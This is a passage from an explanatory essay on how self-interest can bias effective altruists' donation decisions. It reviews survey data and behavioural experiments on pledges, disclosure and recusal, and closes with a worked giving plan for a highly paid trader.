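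If two people earn $50,000 and $400,000 and both give 5 per cent, the poorer one keeps $47,500 and the richer one keeps $380,000. This would disappoint Singer, who thinks richer people should give a larger share. Because the share doesn't rise with income, it is also hard to believe that most effective altruists give little only because they can't afford more. But the flat share doesn't support the suspicion that the richer ones find excuses to give a smaller share.

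Effective altruists aren't the only people who give a similar share of their income whether they earn a little or a lot. By one estimate, Americans give between about 1.6 and 2.1 per cent of their income at nearly every income level. American effective altruists who weren't students gave 7.94 per cent of theirs, averaged over several years of surveys. Many people may pick a percentage and stick to it. The survey has a noticeable spike at 10 per cent, and its supplement, Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, reports that 39 per cent of people who had ever taken the 10% pledge gave at least a tenth of their income in 2019, compared with 11 per cent of everyone else, though some of the pledgers had signed too recently for the pledge to cover that year.

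The numbers are worse for people who said they were earning to give. A researcher who works on the survey later posted that the median donation in this group was $2,000, or 4.58 per cent of income, and that only about 30 per cent of the group gave a tenth of their income. Someone who gives away 4.58 per cent still keeps more than they would have earned in the alternative job if their own pays 5 per cent more, so most of these people had probably not given up much by choosing a lucrative career.

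A more generous reading is possible, because many of them were new to the movement and some may have been saving to give later. Those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of about 20 per cent. This could mean that people give much more once they are established, or that those who lost interest stopped answering surveys.

The same problem affects the evidence on whether people give as much as they planned. Among 441 people whom the researchers matched across two surveys, the median person gave $68 more in 2019 than they had planned. But when the researchers compared all respondents' plans with all respondents' donations, the median donation was about $450 lower than the median planned amount. Rethink Priorities suggests that people who kept to their plans may have been more willing to answer the next survey, as pledgers who had kept their promise probably were.

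Nobody checked the donations against tax records, and 31 per cent of respondents skipped the question about giving. If none of those people gave a tenth of their income, the proportion of respondents who did would fall from 20 to about 14 per cent. The survey is also weak evidence about the rich, because only 14 respondents earned $500,000 or more. The six who earned over $1 million gave 35 per cent of all the money donated.

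### What nobody has measured

The survey compares people on different incomes, so it can't show what happens when one person gets richer. A better study would follow the same effective altruists for years and record what share of each pay rise they gave away.

There seems to be no published research on how effective altruists respond when an argument for keeping money no longer holds, or on whether they look harder for flaws in the case for giving now than in the case for giving later. The Cornell experiment in which students examined an unwelcome hypothesis more carefully shows how a researcher might test the second question, but it did not involve donations.

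Willingness to accept binding terms is also largely unstudied. Many of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares, but someone who cared only moderately about charity might pledge to get the company's match, so a pledge doesn't show what they would do without the match.

The EA Survey has not included a question about how much people donate since 2020, partly to make room for other questions. Its latest data on giving by income therefore predate the collapse of FTX and the rise in Anthropic's value that made many Anthropic employees rich.

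## Checks that limit self-interest in decisions about money

Leah may never know whether the prospect of $300,000 a year has biased her, but she can still commit to giving before she has a chance to change her mind. This helps people who mean well today but might be less generous in ten years. It can't correct a plan that was too selfish to begin with. For that, she needs a better way of judging the arguments, and perhaps somebody else to judge them.

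### Giving money away before getting used to it

People become reluctant to part with things once they own them, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Giving What We Can's *Giving effectively by hacking your psychology* (2022) therefore advises donors to transfer their donations automatically and as early as possible. Ideally the employer sends the donation straight from the donor's pre-tax salary, so it never reaches their bank account. Like Cohen's voter with a standing order, these donors don't have to decide again every month.

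If Leah gives half of her salary automatically, $12,500 goes to charity each month. If she waited until December, she would have to give away $150,000 at once, after months of seeing the money build up in her account. Automatic giving takes almost no effort, but she can cancel it in minutes. She should set a percentage instead of a fixed sum, because if her salary rose to $500,000, a fixed $12,500 a month would be only 30 per cent of it. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that automatic donors give more.

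Giving What We Can also suggests that donors might let their investments grow and give late in life, when they want to buy fewer things. But the endowment effect may make it harder to give by then, because someone who has owned the money for 40 years has had plenty of time to get attached to it.

An income cap, such as the living allowance in Giving What We Can's Further Pledge, is a stricter commitment. If Leah set hers at $60,000, the charity job's salary, she would donate the other $240,000 and have no financial reason to prefer trading. She wouldn't gain from a pay rise either, whereas if she gave half her income, she would keep $50,000 of every extra $100,000.

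The cap has drawbacks. Leah couldn't build up savings as her pay rose, and she might not bother to seek a promotion that would benefit only charities. She could also be biased about how large an allowance she needs. If she decided she needed $90,000 instead of $60,000, charities would lose $30,000 a year. Too few people have taken the Further Pledge to show how well caps work, and those who do are probably less tempted by money than most.

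### Binding terms and flexibility

An irrevocable transfer is the strongest protection against a change of heart, because the donor no longer owns the money. Nina can make one by putting the bonus she already has into a donor-advised fund. An entrepreneur who only hopes to have money can sign a founder pledge, a legally binding contract to give away a share of whatever they make from selling their stake in a company.

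Suppose a founder pledges 20 per cent of the proceeds from her shares when they are worth $200,000, giving up $40,000 on paper. If she sells the shares for $50 million eight years later, she owes charities $10 million. If her pledge is revocable, like those of Anthropic's founders, she would have to decide whether to keep it when she already had the $10 million. Even under a binding pledge, she owes nothing while she holds on to the shares if the pledge covers only the proceeds of a sale.

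Binding terms also take away flexibility that many donors want. In two experiments with real donations, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that people who changed their minds about giving often wanted to keep their options open, whereas economists usually expect them to want commitment. A substantial minority changed their minds because they felt tempted to give.

Wanting flexibility isn't necessarily selfish. Suppose Nina might need $20,000 of her bonus for medical treatment. She could put $30,000 in a donor-advised fund and keep the other $20,000 in her own name until the risk had passed. This would commit most of the money to charity and still let her pay for treatment. If she refused any binding commitment because emergencies might happen, a friend could fairly ask how much she expected them to cost.

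### Why revocable promises can still help

Charities often accept promises that people can freely break, though these seem almost useless because anyone who wants to refuse can promise now and back out later. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) investigated why in *The Pledging Puzzle*, with 512 participants at the University of California, San Diego, who had to attend two sessions exactly a week apart.

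In the first session, the researchers asked participants to donate $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. Some participants could give immediately or refuse, others could promise to give the following week or refuse, and the rest could choose any of the three. The promise was not binding, since participants agreed that the researchers would ask again in a week and that they would make their final decision then. The researchers sent a thank-you email to a random selection of those who promised.

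| Choices in the first week | Gave immediately | Promised | Promisers who backed out | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give or refuse | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Promise or refuse, no email | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give, promise or refuse, no email | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |
| Give, promise or refuse, with email | 21% | 48% | 48% | 46% |

With promises alone, giving was about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when people could also give immediately and the researchers thanked those who promised, giving rose by 15 points.

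Andreoni and Serra-Garcia think many people promise to donate because refusing is unpleasant and a promise lets them put it off. If people can also give immediately, the keenest donors do so, partly because it makes them look generous. Most of those who promise instead are undecided, so the charity can send them a thank-you email that makes backing out more uncomfortable. People who received the email when they could also have given immediately reported feeling more pressure to donate, though they didn't like the charity any less. The email made little difference when nobody could give immediately.

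Revocable pledges therefore seem to work better when somebody follows them up. That is useful for Giving What We Can, but an experiment with $5 and a one-week delay can't show what would happen with $50,000 and ten years. The evidence that the email made people less likely to back out was also borderline. Among people who could have given immediately but chose to promise instead, seven in ten of those who received no email gave nothing. Unlike Nina, they had no investment returns to wait for, but she should probably still ask somebody to remind her.

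### Judging the options before knowing which one pays

A binding promise could commit Leah to the wrong thing, so she also needs to protect her judgement. She can do this by examining the evidence before she learns which answer would make her richer.

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) tested this approach in experiments with over 9,000 people. Most played an adviser who recommended one of two gambles to a client. Gamble A had a 60 per cent chance of paying $2. Gamble B had either an 80 or a 40 per cent chance, with equal probability. Advisers saw the result of one random draw from B as a clue. They earned 15 cents for recommending one particular gamble, which was often the worse one for the client.

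For example, after a losing draw, B had only a 50 per cent chance of paying out. An adviser who recommended B anyway gained 15 cents, while a client who followed the advice lost 20 cents on average. Most clients followed the advice.

When the clue and the commission pointed in different directions, 79 per cent of advisers who learned about the commission before seeing the clue recommended the gamble that paid them, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the clue first. Both groups had the same information by the time they decided. Showing advisers both at once didn't help, so they seem to need time to absorb the evidence before they learn about the commission.

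The researchers then let advisers choose the order. When the choice was free, 45 per cent of ordinary participants and 55 per cent of those who said they worked in finance or law asked for the clue first. Thirty per cent were willing to give up 5 cents, a third of their commission, to see the clue first, while 41 per cent would pay to see the commission first. Many who chose the clue first said they wanted to avoid bias. People who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first.

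Advisers had only a 75 per cent chance of getting the order they chose, which let the researchers separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each one. Among advisers who got their choice, those who wanted to see the commission first were about 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the gamble that paid them than those who wanted the clue first. This difference disappeared among advisers who didn't get their choice. Advisers who had asked for the clue first were about 9 points more likely to give self-serving advice if they saw the commission first instead, so wanting to be fair didn't by itself prevent biased advice.

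Leah could apply this by deciding how to compare jobs, and estimating how much good each would do, before she asked about pay. A friend could easily remove the salaries from the job descriptions, though she would still know that traders earn more than charity workers. This approach is also only a partial remedy, since most advisers who saw the clue first still took the commission. An organisation that wants its staff to work this way should probably make it compulsory, because the people who need it most may avoid it.

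### Making the case against yourself

People who already know which answer would benefit them financially can still look for flaws in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a road accident, with one student in each pair claiming $100,000 from the other. They had half an hour to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they didn't settle, the claimant would get whatever a judge had awarded. The results counted towards their course grades.

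Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, half of the pairs also read a note explaining that people in lawsuits often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to list their weaknesses. The effect was large:

| Result | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 of 26 | 1 of 23 |
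| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In earlier research, Babcock and Loewenstein had only told people about the bias, and this changed nothing. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Nina might therefore learn more from writing down three reasons why investing the bonus could be a mistake than from reading another book on motivated reasoning.

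Making a list takes only a few minutes, but it might not work as well for Nina as it did for the students. They could earn a reward for predicting the award accurately, whereas nobody will ever tell her the right answer. She could also list three weak objections and feel more confident than before. To prevent this, she could ask somebody who favours giving now whether she had included their best argument. The students kept their lists private, so honesty couldn't hurt them in the negotiation. A charity that published its employees' lists might get less candid ones.

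### Imagining that you could be anyone affected

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society as if they didn't know their own place in it, an idea he called the veil of ignorance. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this into a short exercise. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth into its path. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, so that pushing would give them a five in six chance of survival, and said what they would selfishly want to happen. They then judged the original case.

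People who did the exercise were more likely to approve of saving the larger number. The exercise also affected a real choice between a more effective charity and a less effective one. To check whether people were just responding to the arithmetic, the researchers ran a similar test about a self-driving car, in which some participants imagined very unequal odds. Imagining equal odds had a stronger effect, which suggests that impartiality explained the result.

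The exercise can also reduce self-serving judgements. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived slightly earlier. Without the exercise, 66 per cent of people aged 18 to 30 said yes, compared with 33 per cent of people aged 60 or over. Among people who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient, the figure was 62 per cent in both age groups. But only 37 of the people who did the exercise were 60 or over, and the figure for that age group fell to 55 per cent when the researchers included people who had failed a comprehension check.

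The exercise arguably favours one moral theory. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient will usually want the doctor to save the most years of life, so a person who believes in "first come, first served" might think the exercise leaves out what is important. This matters less for effective altruists, who mostly want to count everyone's wellbeing equally.

The exercise may demand too much of them. Suppose Leah is deciding whether to give another $30,000, which would save six lives at $5,000 each. If she had an equal chance of being herself or any one of the six, she would want the money given. The same would be true of the next $30,000, and she would end up near Singer's strong principle. The veil is therefore more useful for comparing ways to use a donation than for deciding how much to keep.

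### Outside review and recusal

The consultant who worked on the medical device couldn't see the bias in each estimate, so private exercises might not have been enough. An outside reviewer might notice that nearly every estimate was biased in the same direction. Review takes time and sometimes costs money, and people may be reluctant to show a reviewer their finances.

The choice of reviewer matters. In his critique of effective altruism, Zhang gave the example of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. It paid a sympathetic consultancy to study whether companies could mass-produce meat from cultured cells. The results were much more positive than those of an earlier and, in Zhang's view, more careful study by a sceptic whom Open Philanthropy had funded. Ideally, somebody without a stake in the answer would choose the reviewer, but this can be difficult in a small movement.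 Zhang left Open Philanthropy off his list of organisations that needed independent assessment because so many potential reviewers depended on its money.

A reviewer's advice doesn't help much if the biased person still makes the decision. Recusal solves this by keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the decision. Zabel, for example, could have recused herself from assessing the Wytham Abbey grant. Moore, who studies conflicts of interest, argues in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should try harder to eliminate these conflicts instead of only disclosing them.

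When someone is recused from a decision, the organisation loses their expertise. It can reduce this loss by letting the person answer factual questions and then leave before the others discuss what to do. But recusal changes little if a chief executive leaves the room and the deputies all know which answer would please the boss. Paying AI safety staff in cash is sometimes better than recusal because it removes part of the conflict and keeps the expert in the discussion.

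### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is much easier than recusal, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on it. When an adviser discloses a conflict, listeners are supposed to trust the advice less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. People generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. Advisers can also become more biased after disclosing it. Some feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, and others exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

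Suppose a project is worth $100,000. An adviser with a hidden stake in it says it is worth $120,000, and the listener believes it. If the adviser had disclosed the stake, they might have said $140,000, and the listener might have subtracted only $10,000. The listener would then overestimate the project's value by $30,000 instead of $20,000.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations for the extra bias in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that disclosure could hurt the people it was meant to protect. The idea that advisers feel entitled to exaggerate deserves some caution because it is a form of moral licensing, a theory with a poor replication record. The other explanation, that advisers exaggerate deliberately, doesn't depend on that theory. Sah and colleagues (2013) also found that people can trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure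 to follow it, perhaps because they worry that ignoring it would look like an accusation of dishonesty.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that feedback, penalties and social norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This is a problem for effective altruism, where the adviser may well be sincere.

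In a later experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had participants with reputations to protect give clients information about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition probably works less well for advice about charities, because donors rarely find out whether the advice was good.

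None of this is a good argument for secrecy. Karnofsky's readers need to know that he is married to Anthropic's president so they can seek a second opinion or check his proposals more carefully. Disclosure is useful if it leads them to do so, but it shouldn't reassure them.

### Firm rules against doing wrong for a good end

FTX's customers needed Bankman-Fried to follow a rule against taking their money, however much good he thought he could do with it. Merely disclosing that he wanted to give his fortune away wouldn't have helped them much.

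The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known case for such rules in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thought evolution had given people a tendency to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for everyone's benefit, so a person's conviction that cheating would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfectly rational being might sometimes be right to break a moral rule. But he argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware" and so should have rules that they keep even when breaking them seems justified.

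Suppose a founder becomes convinced on 100 occasions that secretly using customers' money would do good. On ten of them the founder is right, and using the money does $10 million worth of good each time. On the other 90, it does $5 million worth of harm each time. Acting on every conviction would do $100 million of good and $450 million of harm, so always refusing would be better, even though it would mean missing the good. With these gains and losses, acting on such convictions would be worthwhile only if the founder were right more than a third of the time.

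People with a firm rule will sometimes follow it when breaking it would have been better. They can also interpret it in a way that suits them, for example by calling customers' money a loan. And a rule works only on people who accept it, which Bankman-Fried didn't, according to Ellison. An independent audit would have protected customers better than his promise to be honest, because it wouldn't have depended on his beliefs.

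These rules also give little guidance on most of the choices in which effective altruists might rationalise. Ordinary morality forbids Leah to defraud her clients, but it doesn't determine whether she should give away 10 or 50 per cent of her salary.

### Zhang's remedies for groups

Zhang was wary of relying on individuals to fix a problem that affected a whole movement, although he thought everyone should try to reason better. His proposals included:

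- teaching newcomers to be sceptical, and trying harder to attract people from different backgrounds who have high standards of reasoning
- paying outsiders to assess effective altruist organisations, and supporting them socially when they are critical
- rewarding employees who disagree with their organisation
- encouraging more people to consider jobs outside effective altruism
- keeping the movement's habit of vigorous debate, and holding more important discussions in public

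Newcomers could be especially useful because they haven't yet built a career on the movement's conclusions, but they also have the most to gain from pleasing potential employers. Zhang, who had benefited from tough internal reviews at Rethink Priorities, thought such reviews could improve research. But he thought colleagues would probably share the same blind spots about whether the organisation's overall strategy made sense.

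Zhang was reluctant to push people towards jobs outside the movement because he believed that most could do more good inside it. Public discussion also has drawbacks, since some information is sensitive and people may be less frank in public.

He also argued for keeping cost-effectiveness estimates even though people can manipulate them, because verbal judgements are even easier to manipulate and harder for a critic to check. This seems right. A reviewer can see that Nina raised eight estimates by 10 per cent each, but would struggle to find the same bias in a paragraph saying that the vaccination campaign looked promising.

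Zhang wasn't confident that his remedies would work, and noted that many earlier attempts to fix the movement's problems had failed. An organisation could test some of the remedies cheaply, for example by sending a random half of its grant proposals to outside reviewers and comparing how well the two groups of grants turned out.

### A written plan for a highly paid job

Suppose Leah has an offer of the $300,000 trading job and wants to combine several of these checks. She already knows that the charity values her work as much as $90,000 a year in donations. Before accepting, she lists the weaknesses in her case for trading and asks herself what share of the salary she would advise a stranger with the same family and debts to give. She then writes this plan:

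| Part of the plan | What she writes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Giving share | Half of her salary up to $300,000, and 80 per cent of anything above that | Keeping most of every pay rise |
| Date | Automatic transfers from her first payday, and a review every 1 March | Putting off the decision |
| Reviewer | A former tutor who doesn't work in finance or depend on donations | Judging her own case |
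| Conditions for leaving | Her yearly donations fall below what her work would be worth to the charity, or her employer asks her to deceive a client | Finding new reasons to stay |

In her first year, she gives $150,000 and keeps $150,000. If her pay rose to $500,000, she would give $310,000 and keep $190,000. If she instead gave half of everything, she would keep $250,000.

The plan allows her to stop giving for up to a year if she becomes ill or has to support a relative. She can also change it, but only at the March review and after explaining why to the tutor, so she can't rewrite it the week a bonus arrives. She can't take back donations she has already made, but she hasn't bound herself to keep donating.

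The plan's main weakness is that Leah chose the numbers. If half was too little, she could follow the plan perfectly and still keep too much. The tutor can question the share before she signs, but may be too polite to. The tutor also can't check whether she is following the plan without seeing her payslips and donation receipts, so Leah agrees to send them every year.

After three years, Leah has donated $450,000. She then buys an expensive flat near the office and wants to cut her giving to 25 per cent of her $300,000 salary, or $75,000 a year. She tells the tutor that a shorter commute will make her a better trader. That may be true, but the charity still values her work at $90,000 a year, more than she would be donating, so the cut would meet one of her conditions for leaving.

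The tutor can't force her to give more or resign. She could raise her donations to at least $90,000, apply for the charity job, or admit she is staying because she likes the flat and the money. But unless her circumstances have changed, she can't honestly still claim that she does more good as a trader.
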